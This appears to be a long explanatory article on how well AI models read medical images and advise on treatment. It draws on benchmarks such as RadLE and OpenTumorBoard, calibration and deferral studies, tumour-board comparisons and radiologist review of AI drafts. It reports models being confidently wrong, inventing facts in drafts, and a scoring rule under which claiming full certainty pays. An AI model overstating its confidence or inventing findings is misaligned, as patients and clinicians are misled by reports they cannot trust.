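Most benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) cites Kalai and colleagues' argument that tests reward guessing when they don't penalize wrong answers. The two versions of Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, show how much the scoring rule matters.

The first version of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) used 50 hard X-ray, CT and MRI cases, each with one definite diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five frontier models each gave one diagnosis per case, which scored 1 for an exact match and 0.5 if partly correct. Radiologists averaged 83% and trainees 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 29%, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored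 1%. The prompt allowed only a diagnosis, with no statement of uncertainty, so the test could not show whether a model would have declined the cases it got wrong.

Two months later, the lab ran the same cases on the new Gemini 3 Pro and published the results in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). The model scored 51% through Google's web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API. The lab had kept the cases private, so the improvement probably reflects better reading of images.

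Gemini 3 Pro's lead over the trainees is less certain than the title suggests. In the first paper's breakdown by type of image, trainees scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which averages 56%, not 45%. If the breakdown is right, Gemini roughly matched the trainees. Either way, it scored well below the radiologists.

The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, which has 200 cases and a different scoring rule. Readers rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 or answer "I don't know", which scores zero. A correct answer with high confidence earns the full 10 points, and a wrong answer with high confidence loses 10. The maximum score is 2,000.

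Suppose two models each diagnose 120 of the 200 cases correctly and state full confidence whenever they answer. The first gets the other 80 wrong and scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. The second declines 60 of those 80, gets 20 wrong, and scores 1,200 − 200 = 1,000. Their accuracy is the same, but the second model would give 20 patients a confident misdiagnosis instead of 80.

The CRASH Lab tested 16 models this way. Radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and nearly as accurate as the radiologists, so the remaining gap on this test has more to do with confident errors than with finding the diagnosis. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined more cases. Open models and those built for medicine did especially badly because they attempted nearly every case and were often wrong. Meta's Muse Spark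 1.1 was best on a separate index of how well a model hands over the cases it is unsure of.

The scoring rule is still lenient by medical standards. A wrong answer loses only as many points as a right one gains, so answering with full confidence raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold would be 95% only if a wrong answer lost 19 times as many points as a right one gained. The rule may also discourage models from expressing doubt. If losses match gains at every level of confidence, a model that is 60% likely to be right gains an average of 2 points by risking 10 but only 1 point by risking 5, so it scores best by claiming to be certain.

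Even the radiologists earned less than half of the points, because the cases are unusually hard. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would be confidently wrong in routine work. Leading models in this round, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, already have successors, and the lab plans to add new models as they appear.

### Stated confidence on brain scans

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested models' stated confidence on a simpler question, whether a slice of a brain MRI shows a tumour or other gross abnormality. Eight open models answered for 3,888 slices and gave their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Of these slices, 1,206 came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 70% of those showed a tumour or the effects of treatment. The other 2,682 slices came from healthy volunteers.

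The models were poor at the task but confident. MedGemma's average confidence was 95%, and it missed more than half of the abnormal slices.

The researchers then tried every possible threshold on the patients' slices and used the correct answers to find the best one, an advantage a hospital would not have. Even so, no threshold brought any model's selective risk down to 5% or less. When the limit on selective risk was 10%, Gemma 4 could answer 24.4% of slices and no other model could answer more than 2.5%. When the limit was 20%, two models could answer about half of the slices or more.

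Gemma 4's confidence scores show why the thresholds worked so badly. The scores depended mostly on which answer the model gave, rather than on whether it was right. They averaged 97% when it reported an abnormality and 90.5% when it reported none, and each average was the same for right and wrong answers. Accepting every "yes" regardless of confidence covered 51.9% of slices at the 20% limit, slightly more than the best confidence threshold (48.3%).

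A score like this can look useful with one group of patients and be harmful with another. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues express this by splitting the covariance between confidence and correctness, which is positive when higher confidence goes with right answers:

covariance = q(1 − q) × (C_yes − C_no) × (A_yes − A_no) + W

Here q is the share of "yes" answers, C_yes and C_no are the model's average confidence in each answer, and A_yes and A_no are the shares of each answer that are right. W is the part that comes from the model being more confident when a given answer is right than when the same answer is wrong. A hospital needs W because the rest depends on which patients it scans.

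Gemma 4 is more confident when it answers "yes". Most of its "yes" answers about the glioma patients were right, so its confidence and correctness rose together. For the healthy volunteers, every "yes" was wrong and every "no" was right, so its most confident answers were wrong. The correlation between confidence and correctness reversed from one group to the other for all eight models.

The same happens within one source of scans if abnormalities become rarer, because false alarms then make up a larger share of the "yes" answers, as with the software that detects brain bleeds. In the glioma set, 17% of Gemma 4's "yes" answers were wrong, but 81% would be wrong if only 10% of the slices were abnormal. A hospital therefore could not safely use a threshold set in its cancer clinic for patients with headaches.

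Confidence was also a poor indicator of difficult cases. The models found at most 46% of the smallest lesions, but their average confidence was almost the same for small lesions as for large ones.

Some apparent errors may have been reasonable answers, because the reference came from several types of MRI and a lesion might not have been visible on the one slice the model received. But when four models were tested only on large lesions and on normal slices far from any lesion, none met the 5% limit. These were fairly small open models, so a frontier model might do better.

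### Training for better calibration

Recalibration is the easiest remedy. For example, if a hospital finds that answers given with 95% confidence are right 70% of the time, it relabels them as 70%. Byun recommends this for medical models in general. Recalibration makes the stated confidence more accurate but does not change how the cases rank by confidence, so the sets of answers that software can accept by applying a confidence cutoff stay the same. In the brain MRI study, coverage at each limit would not change.

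Changing the order requires new information. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) retrained two models on four versions of each question. The versions paired either the real image or a black one with either the original wrong options or replacements. Each model answered every version ten times, and training pushed its stated confidence towards the share it got right, such as 30% for three correct answers. Training also penalised a model if removing the image lowered its accuracy but left its confidence unchanged.

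The method cut calibration error by at least 60% on average. The results for MedGemma show how much this figure can hide:

| Test questions | Calibration error, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (same source as training) | 15 → 18 points | 0.63 → 0.93 |
| PMC-VQA (new source) | 45 → 10 points | 0.53 → 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA (new source, hardest) | 66 → 18 points | 0.49 → 0.51 |

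On MedXpertQA, the retrained model was right 23% of the time and its confidence matched its accuracy far better than before, but its confidence scores still could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Retraining had lowered its confidence on hard questions in general. On questions like those in its training, the scores became very good at identifying errors, although calibration got slightly worse. A hospital that wants to hand over risky cases needs scores that identify errors, and the evidence that retraining provides them is weakest on unfamiliar questions.

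Tang and Chen's model, OmniMed-Jev, receives a list of possible answers, such as "effusion present" and "effusion absent", and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. They compared it with a model that wrote its answers, built on the same base model and trained on the same images. On three of four kinds of task, the measured gap between probabilities and actual accuracy was 9 to 126 times smaller for OmniMed-Jev, while the two models' accuracy was similar. The model that wrote text did better on the fourth, counting blood cells.

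Each test had only 126 or 200 images, and OmniMed-Jev also received more detailed training signals, which may account for part of the gain. The method does not cover free-text reports, because nobody can list every possible report. A hospital could use such a model alongside a report writer to attach probabilities to a fixed list of urgent findings. Diseases outside the list would have no score.

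### What happens to the cases handed over

Critics object that handing uncertain cases to a radiologist moves errors instead of removing them. Suppose a radiologist reading all 100 scans in the earlier example would make five errors. If software accepts the model's 70 most confident answers, those answers alone contain eight errors. The stricter threshold accepts 40 answers with two errors, the same 5% rate as the radiologist's. But if those 40 are the easy scans, the radiologist might have read them all correctly. Handing over cases improves safety only if the model makes fewer errors on the accepted cases than a radiologist would on the same cases. Comparing the model's selective risk with a radiologist's average error rate therefore unfairly favors the model.

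The radiologist also receives harder cases than before. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026, in Hebrew), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study in which professionals reading difficult X-rays reached the right diagnosis about 37% of the time, yet their confidence stayed high. Cases that are hard for a model are not always hard for people, but when they are, the radiologist who takes over may also be overconfident.

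Learning that a model has declined to make a prediction can also affect the doctor. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had each patient's history, test results and chest X-ray, and decided separately whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease).

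Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw a program's score for every disease. For the other group, the researchers hid the wrong scores and showed the message "the model defers to you". They used the known diagnoses to identify the wrong scores, and also hid a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system. The results below cover only the diseases for which they hid a score or would have hidden one.

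| | No AI | Score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong scores stopped the program from prompting unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed 42% of the treatments patients needed, compared with 31% without AI. Overall accuracy was not significantly lower than without AI, but the kinds of error had changed, and in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

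Jabbour and colleagues suggest that when the program deferred on a disease, clinicians took this as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though every clinician in that group had ticked a box confirming that the message did not mean this. Another possibility is that the scores still on the screen drew attention to the other diseases. If the program shows a high score for pneumonia and defers on heart failure, a doctor may give antibiotics without considering heart failure.

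Experience with decision-support software may help. The share of missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such software before, compared with 13 among the others, although the study was too small to test this difference properly. Tiredness could also have contributed to the increases, because every clinician did the cases without AI first, and the study was an online survey with no real patients. Even so, it undermines the common practice of estimating the benefit of deferring cases to doctors by combining a model's accepted answers with doctors' unaided results. Those estimates assume that doctors handle a deferred case as if there had been no model.

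An alternative is to show a reliability warning with every answer. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of chest imaging in which readers handled a model's suggestions more effectively when the model's confidence was higher. But more persuasive explanations made readers accept more wrong suggestions as well as more right ones.

*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammogram screening system that indicates how far the radiologist should trust each AI reading. Its sensitivity was 93%, and 94.6% of its negative results were correct. In ordinary screening, well over 99% of women have no cancer, so even a program that cleared everyone would have more than 99% of its negative results correct. The test must therefore have included an unusually large share of cancers, and the brain MRI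 results show how much a confidence score can change when disease becomes rarer.

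## Treatment recommendations

A doctor who reads a wrong finding in a report may notice that it does not fit the patient and look again. If the model also recommends a treatment, the doctor may lose that chance to catch the error, because the model bases its advice on its own findings.

### From image to advice

The man in the invented report has pneumonia, a small effusion and a new 9 mm nodule. To advise on his treatment, a model has to complete five steps:

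| Step | What it involves for this man | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Read the image | Find the pneumonia, the effusion and the nodule | Missing the nodule |
| Add the history and tests | Judge how ill he is from his breathing, blood pressure and blood tests | Sending a very sick man home |
| Choose a guideline | Use the current local one for pneumonia caught outside hospital | Using one for infections caught in hospital |
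| Check for contraindications | Ask about allergies and check his kidney function | Recommending penicillin although he is allergic to it |
| Order the next steps | Start antibiotics now and arrange a chest CT | Leaving out the CT |

Some errors in reading the image lead to errors in the treatment recommendation. A model that misses the nodule can choose the right guideline and antibiotic and still leave out the CT. Other errors, such as missing the small effusion, would probably not change the man's treatment.

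Contraindications are reasons not to give a patient an otherwise suitable treatment, and they are often found in the patient's history rather than the scan. *OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge et al., 2026) describes a real example from a tumour board, a meeting of specialists that decides on a cancer patient's treatment. Someone proposed more radiotherapy to the area where a patient's prostate had been. The radiation oncologist found that the area had already received 71.8 gray, a high dose, so the board chose instead to monitor how fast a blood marker of prostate cancer was rising. A model given only the latest scan would have had no record of the earlier dose.

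### How errors combine

Suppose a model's findings are right in 80% of cases. When they are right, its advice is right 90% of the time. When they are wrong, its advice is still right 30% of the time, because some wrong findings do not affect treatment. Overall:

share of advice that is right = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78

Of every 100 patients, 22 get the wrong treatment advice. For 14 of them, a wrong finding leads to the wrong advice, and for the other eight, the model reads the image correctly but recommends the wrong treatment. Another six patients get the right advice despite wrong findings, so a study that checks only the advice would count them as successes.

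Suppose a model reads the image correctly in 80% of cases, and recommends the right treatment in 90% of those cases and 30% of the rest. Its recommendations are then right in 78% of cases overall. A study that gives the model a correct written report would measure only the 90%, which is 12 points too high for a model that has to read the image itself. In this example, improving the reading also helps more than improving the recommendations. Reading 90% of images correctly would raise the overall figure to 84%, while recommending the right treatment in 95% of correctly read cases would raise it to only 82%.

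There is some evidence that errors spread in this way. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg et al., 2025) tested AMIE, a Google system that consults with patients by text chat and can interpret the images they send. When specialists judged that AMIE or a human doctor had reported something the image did not show, the right diagnosis was less likely to be among the top three. The doctors' accuracy fell more than AMIE's. The false findings may not have caused the misdiagnoses, since a difficult case could produce both.

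### Benchmarks that include images

Few tests of treatment advice give the model any images. *MTBBench* (2025) is a partial exception. Its questions imitate the work of molecular tumour boards, which use genetic and tissue tests to plan cancer care. One part has 390 questions about 26 patients with head and neck cancer. The models can open microscope images of the tumours and the results of blood tests before choosing an answer.

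| Subject of the questions | Lowest and highest accuracy among ten models |
|---|---|
| Microscope images | 42–63% |
| Blood tests | 61–83% |
| Survival and recurrence | 42–66% |

The models did better with blood tests than with images, although the questions may also have differed in difficulty. Another part has 183 questions about 40 patients whose written records and genetic results build up over time. No model was right more than 57% of the time when predicting whether a cancer would return. Specialists often cannot foresee a recurrence either, so this score means little without a human score for comparison.

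Extra tools, such as a program trained on pathology slides, improved results by up to 9.0% in the first part and 11.2% in the second. The models tested were older, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini. The benchmark also provides only indirect evidence about treatment, because most of its questions concern diagnosis and prognosis.

OpenTumorBoard tests treatment decisions more directly. Li and colleagues built it from YouTube recordings of 219 tumour board meetings, which cover 611 patients. For each patient, a model receives a written summary and the slides the board saw, which include scans, microscope images and test results. Software first removed anything the board could not have known when it decided, such as the result of an operation it was about to recommend.

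In the first task, the model answers questions that specialists faced during the meetings. A second language model compares each answer with what the specialist said and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 3 means the answer is broadly right but omits something important, such as a condition or a reason. A score of 4 means only minor details are missing.

The best of nine models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 3.43 on 4,844 questions. It received GPT-5.4's one-line captions of the slides rather than the images. The best model that received the images, Gemma 4 31B, scored 3.08. These scores do not show whether the images helped, because no model did the task both with and without them. The leading commercial models were not tested on this task, so 3.43 probably understates what current models can do.

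DeepSeek's results also varied with the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Score out of 5 | Answers with a critical error | Answers with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting findings | 3.65 | 2.9% | 10.3% |
| Suggesting the next action | 3.46 | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| Recommending treatment | 3.26 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Discussing evidence | 3.23 | 7.0% | 23.5% |
| Suggesting a clinical trial | 3.14 | 6.8% | 31.5% |

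Across all nine models, 5.6% to 43.5% of answers contained a critical error, meaning a contradiction, an invented fact that decides the case, or an unsafe recommendation. DeepSeek made these errors three times as often when it recommended treatment as when it interpreted findings, so a model that explains a finding well can still give bad advice about it.

In the second task, fourteen models, including commercial ones, simulated the whole meeting and reached a conclusion for 184 patients. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6 scored highest, both with 2.78 out of 5. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored 2.53, and MedGemma 27B scored 2.15. A score of 3 means that the model kept the board's overall plan but got a substantial part of it wrong, and a 2 means that the model's plan would have changed the course of the patient's care.

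The scoring treats the board's conclusion as the only record of what should happen, so a model loses points for adding a sensible test that the board did not mention. Li and colleagues have not yet checked the scoring model against clinicians. Three doctors did check 15 of the cases and found that the summaries and conclusions matched the recordings, so the weakness is in the scoring rather than the material.

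### Comparisons with real tumour boards

Other researchers have compared models' advice with the decisions of their own hospital's board. The three comparisons below, in colorectal cancer, melanoma and head and neck cancer, test only the later steps, because doctors had already turned the scans and tissue samples into text.

The largest study reviewed here, *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026), involved 300 patients with colorectal cancer at a university hospital in Ankara. It sorted treatments into six categories, such as surgery, palliative chemotherapy and active surveillance (monitoring without treatment). Gemini 2.5 chose the same category as the hospital's tumor board for 85.0% of patients. MedGemma 27B did so for 70.3% or 73.5%, depending on its temperature, a setting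 that controls how randomly it chooses each word. For comparison, a program that always recommended chemotherapy before or after surgery would have matched the board for 42% of patients.

Gemini's recommendations matched the board's least often when the board chose surgery or another procedure. They matched for only three of these nine patients. For the other six, Gemini recommended palliative chemotherapy, which aims to control a cancer rather than cure it. If surgery offered any of those six a chance of cure, following Gemini's recommendation would have denied them that chance.

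MedGemma tended to overtreat. The board advised surveillance for 84 patients, and at the lower temperature MedGemma recommended chemotherapy before or after surgery for 49 of them. Gemini did so for eight. The comparison is unfair, however, because only Gemini's prompt included the full text of a treatment guideline. Farzaliyeva and colleagues could not fit the guideline into MedGemma's prompt on their own computers. Gemini's lead may therefore come partly from the third step, choosing and following a guideline.

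*Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (Babic, Umihanic et al., 2026) tested four chatbots on the records of 151 melanoma patients from Tuzla, in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The chatbots also received the guidelines that applied in the year of each patient's diagnosis. Without knowing which chatbot had written each recommendation, four oncologists rated how well it agreed with the board's decision.

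| Chatbot | Average agreement (1–4) | Ratings of "disagree" or "strongly disagree" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 Thinking | 3.30 | 6.5% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 3.26 | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.13 | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.04 | 20.7% |

The averages are close, but the rejections in the second column matter more for a patient, and the oncologists rejected about three times as many recommendations from the two weaker chatbots.

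Many of the cases were easy, since the board recommended surgery alone for 68% of patients and 46% had only one realistic option. The example prompt that Babic and colleagues published also lists the patient's previous operations, which may have revealed part of the answer. Differences between the chatbots seemed to matter more when patients might need drug treatment as well, though these groups were small.

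Only the third comparison took place during real meetings. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss-20b, on an ordinary laptop at the university hospital in Mainz, so that no patient data left the hospital. The models received the written registration for 17 patients, including imaging and pathology reports. The board saw the models' advice only after making its decision, as the ethics committee had required.

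Gemma's first-choice treatment matched the board's for six of the 17 patients (35%), and gpt-oss's matched for seven (41%). Gemma's output included everything in the board's first choice for ten patients but did not always prioritize it. These percentages are very uncertain because there were so few patients. The 95% confidence interval for Gemma's 35% is 14% to 62%.

The board changed one of its 17 decisions, adding a follow-up examination after Gemma flagged an additional finding on a staging CT that nobody had followed up. Gemma identified this gap from the written record, not from the scan itself. This suggests that checking records for unaddressed problems could be a good use for such models even where their treatment advice is poor.

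The advice contained some basic mistakes. In some cases, the models mistook a throat examination, in which surgeons had only collected samples, for an operation to remove the tumour. They sometimes ignored earlier radiotherapy recorded in the documents, the kind of fact that made the prostate board change its mind. Gpt-oss required a PET-CT scan (which shows where tissue is unusually active) before going further with five patients, while the board wanted one for a single patient. Extra scans can delay the treatment of a growing tumour, even if recommending them can seem safe.

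### Why agreement is not correctness

Researchers use "concordance" to mean how closely a model's advice matches a board's decision. A model that agreed perfectly with the board would have repeated the board's oversight in the case where Gemma improved the plan. A model also scores lower on concordance when it chooses a different treatment that is just as good.

Agreement rates depend heavily on how finely a study divides the treatment options. Gemma agreed with the Mainz board for 94% of patients on whether to aim for a cure, but for only 35% on the treatment itself. The rates also depend on what counts as a match. Farzaliyeva and colleagues describe studies of an earlier system, IBM's Watson for Oncology, that counted a match if the board's choice was anywhere among the options Watson recommended or listed for consideration. Under that rule, a system can have high concordance even if it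 rarely ranks the board's choice first.

Agreement between models and tumour boards also varies by cancer type. In studies that Babic and colleagues cite, they agreed in 76% of chest cancer cases and 27–33% of liver cancer cases. In sarcoma, a rare and varied group of cancers, models matched the most common recommendation of specialist centres in only 20–60% of cases. Boards can also disagree with one another, so a model that disagrees with one board might have agreed with another.

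Whether advice is good can depend on the hospital. The melanoma raters disagreed mainly about recommendations for drugs such as immunotherapy, which not all of their hospitals could offer. Raters with less access to these drugs tended to rate such advice as less applicable.

The liver cancer study tested more directly whether patients do better when doctors' decisions match a model's, using data from more than 13,000 patients. Patients with early disease lived longer if their treatment had matched the model's recommendation, but those with advanced disease did not. In complex cases, doctors' decisions depended more on liver function than the models' recommendations did. The result for early disease does not prove that the models' advice was better, because doctors may depart from the standard treatment when a patient is frail, and frail patients tend to die sooner whatever treatment they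 receive.

Some studies therefore grade safety separately from concordance. In Ankara, two senior members of the board rated each recommendation on both, without knowing which model had produced it:

| Rating | Gemini 2.5 | MedGemma, low temperature | MedGemma, high temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully agrees with the board | 81.7% | 57.0% | 62.3% |
| Disagrees with the board | 10.7% | 21.7% | 19.7% |
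| Safe | 83.7% | 62.3% | 62.7% |
| Potentially risky | 14.0% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| Harmful | 2.3% | 12.3% | 14.7% |

Gemini's recommendations differed from the board's for 32 patients, but the raters rated only seven of its recommendations harmful. Raising MedGemma's temperature brought its recommendations closer to the board's but did not make them safer. The number rated harmful rose from 37 to 44, although the change in safety ratings was not statistically significant.

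Gemini's 2.3% is encouraging, but the true rate could be almost 5% (the upper 95% confidence limit). The raters also belonged to the board whose decisions were the standard, so they may have been inclined to see departures from those decisions as risky. A model that had to interpret the scans itself would make further errors that this study could not detect.

The Mainz ratings show that advice can score well overall and still be potentially hazardous. Board members gave Gemma's advice a median of 5 out of 6 for medical adequacy, compared with 4 for gpt-oss, but marked it as potentially hazardous in 27% of ratings, compared with 17% for gpt-oss. Some of the difference in hazard ratings may come from gpt-oss recommending so little. A request for another scan is less likely to look hazardous than a definite treatment plan, even if the delay does harm.

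### Harm from what the advice leaves out

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how often AI advice could harm patients. They used 100 text-only cases adapted from real questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists at Stanford. The cases cover ten specialties, including allergy and lung medicine.

For each case, the researchers compiled a long list of actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging a follow-up visit. The lists contained 4,249 actions in total. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9, where 9 means that omitting it could cause severe harm and 1 means that doing it could cause severe harm. Harm counted as severe only if all three agreed. A program then compared each model's advice with the list.

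Among 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering, the best system's answers could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases and the worst system's in 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

Advice that looks nearly complete can still contain a severe omission. NOHARM's main score gives severe, moderate and mild actions weights of 24, 8 and 1. Suppose a patient needs one action in the severe category (perhaps a CT scan for a suspicious nodule), two moderate ones and three mild ones, with a total weight of 24 + 16 + 3 = 43. A model that recommends everything except the severe-category action covers five of the six actions but earns only 19 of the 43 points, or 44%.

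Wrong actions are less common but can be just as serious. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction five days after starting nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised continuing more slowly, with drugs to dampen the reaction, but warned that it could return more severely.

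Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical doctor who does nothing, which would risk severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model did better. This matters for patients who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, but doing nothing is a weak baseline because most patients who see a doctor get some care.

The four tools that look up medical sources had the lowest rates of severe harm and did about equally well. Together with Gemini's results in Ankara, this suggests that access to current guidelines makes advice safer, but neither study isolates the effect, because the systems also differed in other ways. All models did worse when the researchers changed details of a case that should not have affected the advice.

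The share of omissions partly reflects strict marking. The program often counted an action as missing if the model implied it without stating it, and many of the missing actions involved counselling or follow-up, which a specialist writing to a colleague might also leave out. A patient who follows the advice on their own has nobody to fill these gaps, so strict marking is more appropriate for unreviewed use than for a doctor seeking a second opinion.

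In another experiment, 101 American generalists each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. They wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but still scored lower than many models working alone. When they used GPT-5.4, they sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left out good recommendations it had made. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or GPT-5.4 did, because each had made good recommendations that the other had not.

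A second model can also fill some gaps by reviewing the first model's advice. This improved the result when the final reviewer was strong, and a reviewer from a different company tended to help more than self-review. But a reviewer that receives only the written findings cannot notice a nodule the first model missed.

### Consultations with AMIE

AMIE covers more of the steps from interpreting an image to advising a patient than the tumour board studies do. Built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, it asks about symptoms, updates a list of possible diagnoses and requests an image when one would help to decide between them. It then presents its diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment, and answers the patient's questions.

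Saab and colleagues compared AMIE with 19 primary care doctors in 105 invented scenarios. For each scenario, actors playing the patients held one text chat with AMIE and one with a doctor, without knowing which was which. They could send photos of a skin problem, an ECG or documents such as blood test results. Medical specialists then judged the conversations and plans.

AMIE did better on seven of nine measures of how it handled the images and documents, and on 29 of 32 other measures. Specialists rated its treatment plans as more appropriate for all three kinds of material. Its diagnoses were also more accurate overall.

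AMIE's lead in diagnostic accuracy is weaker evidence that it can read images than it may seem. When Saab and colleagues analysed documents, skin photos and ECGs separately, the lead was statistically significant only for documents, which are mostly text, perhaps because each group was small. In separate tests with simulated patients, AMIE put the right diagnosis first in 98% of cases with documents but only 28% of those with ECGs. None of the scenarios included an X-ray, CT or MRI scan.

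The format may also have favoured AMIE, because a language model works in text, while the doctors could not see, hear or examine the patient. The actors had a complete and consistent story, whereas a real patient may forget a drug or leave out an important symptom.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) later tested AMIE with real patients who came to a primary care clinic with urgent problems. AMIE took their histories and suggested possible diagnoses to them. A human supervised in real time and never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. This is good evidence that AMIE can talk to patients safely under supervision, but the study did not test unsupervised treatment advice.

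Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger trial with the American healthcare provider Included Health. Another Google Research post, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, describes that trial as under way and argues that AMIE also needs sound and video, because patients lose information when they have to put physical symptoms into words.

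### Patients who ask a chatbot about a scan

None of these studies had patients upload their own scans to a chatbot and ask what to do. The AMIE study comes closest, but AMIE is a purpose-built system, and the actors sent it prepared images that suited the scenario rather than one slice of a CT scan.

The ten chatbots tested on low back pain did much better on written questions than on scans. This suggests that a patient who has the radiologist's signed report would get better answers by pasting in its text than by uploading the scan. In the example at the start of this section, replacing the model's own findings with a correct report would raise the share of right advice from 78% to 90%.

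To recommend treatment, a chatbot needs facts that are not in the report. Patients usually know their allergies, but they may not know that their kidney function matters or that a previous course of radiotherapy could rule out another. AMIE asks questions before it gives advice, and Saab and colleagues found that its diagnoses were more accurate after a conversation than when the underlying model had only the image. A patient who uploads a picture and accepts the first answer is closer to the image-only case. However, a patient's history can also mislead a chatbot about what an image shows, so a longer conversation does not completely solve the problem.

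False findings and omissions have different consequences. If a chatbot reports a tumour that does not exist, the patient will probably be frightened and see a doctor, who can look at the scan. If it explains a patient's pneumonia well but leaves out the CT for a nodule, the patient has no reason to ask anyone about it.

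## What happens when a radiologist reviews the draft

A hospital that uses draft reports has a radiologist to check them, unlike a patient using a chatbot. Whether the drafts are worth having depends on how many of the model's errors the radiologist catches and whether checking a draft takes less time than writing a report from scratch.

### From draft to signature

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes how Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals in Illinois, tested draft reports in live patient care from November 2023. When a patient's X-ray is complete, software sends it to the model with an earlier X-ray for comparison, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name. The draft is ready about three seconds later. It appears in a template in the dictation program radiologists already use,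 where they edit and sign it.

A radiologist who reads the draft before looking at the images may spend most of the time confirming what the draft mentions, while one who looks at the images first already has an opinion to compare with the text.

Suppose a draft of the invented report adds a pneumothorax that is not there and leaves out the 9 mm nodule. The false pneumothorax is fairly easy to catch, because the radiologist can look at the edge of the lung and see no air. But nothing in the draft prompts the radiologist to check the left upper lobe, where the nodule is. The radiologist will find it only by searching the whole film as carefully as if there were no draft, which uses up much of the time a draft could save.

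Some false statements get through review because the radiologist cannot disprove them from the current film. The radiologist has to open the March film to check "unchanged since March". If the draft mentions a phone call, which the model may have invented, someone has to look in the patient's record or ask whether it took place. Editing can also leave a report that contradicts itself. If the radiologist deletes a false pneumothorax from the findings but overlooks it in the impression, the error remains in the part that the referrer reads.

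Evidence that reviewers miss omissions more often than false statements is limited. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects the published figures. In one study, physicians caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors, and caught omissions about as often as false statements. In another, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists who looked for words missing from reports found 61.8% on average, with individual scores from 42% to 92%. Missing words may be easier to notice than missing findings, because a sentence without a word can stop making sense, but a report that omits a nodule still reads well. These studies tested how well people check text, and checking a draft against a CT scan with hundreds of slices is probably harder.

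### Time and accuracy at Northwestern

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues compared how long the same radiologists took to report 11,980 X-rays with the help of a draft and 11,980 others shortly before they started using drafts. The average time per report fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The margin of error was 21.5 seconds either way, so the true saving could be from about 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists without access to drafts did not get faster over the same period, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation.

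The radiologists' changes amounted to 31% of the draft's word count for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for other parts of the body. The researchers found no sign that the time saved differed between the two groups, so a draft that needs heavy rewording can still be quicker than dictation.

Samir Abboud, a radiologist who co-wrote the study, remembers a much larger effect. *Generative AI speeds medical image analysis without impacting accuracy* (Freeman, 2025) quotes him as saying it was no exaggeration to say that the tool "doubled our efficiency". Abboud may have gained more than the average user, but doubling would mean halving the time per report. A hospital that evaluates drafts by asking radiologists how much time they save could badly overestimate the benefit.

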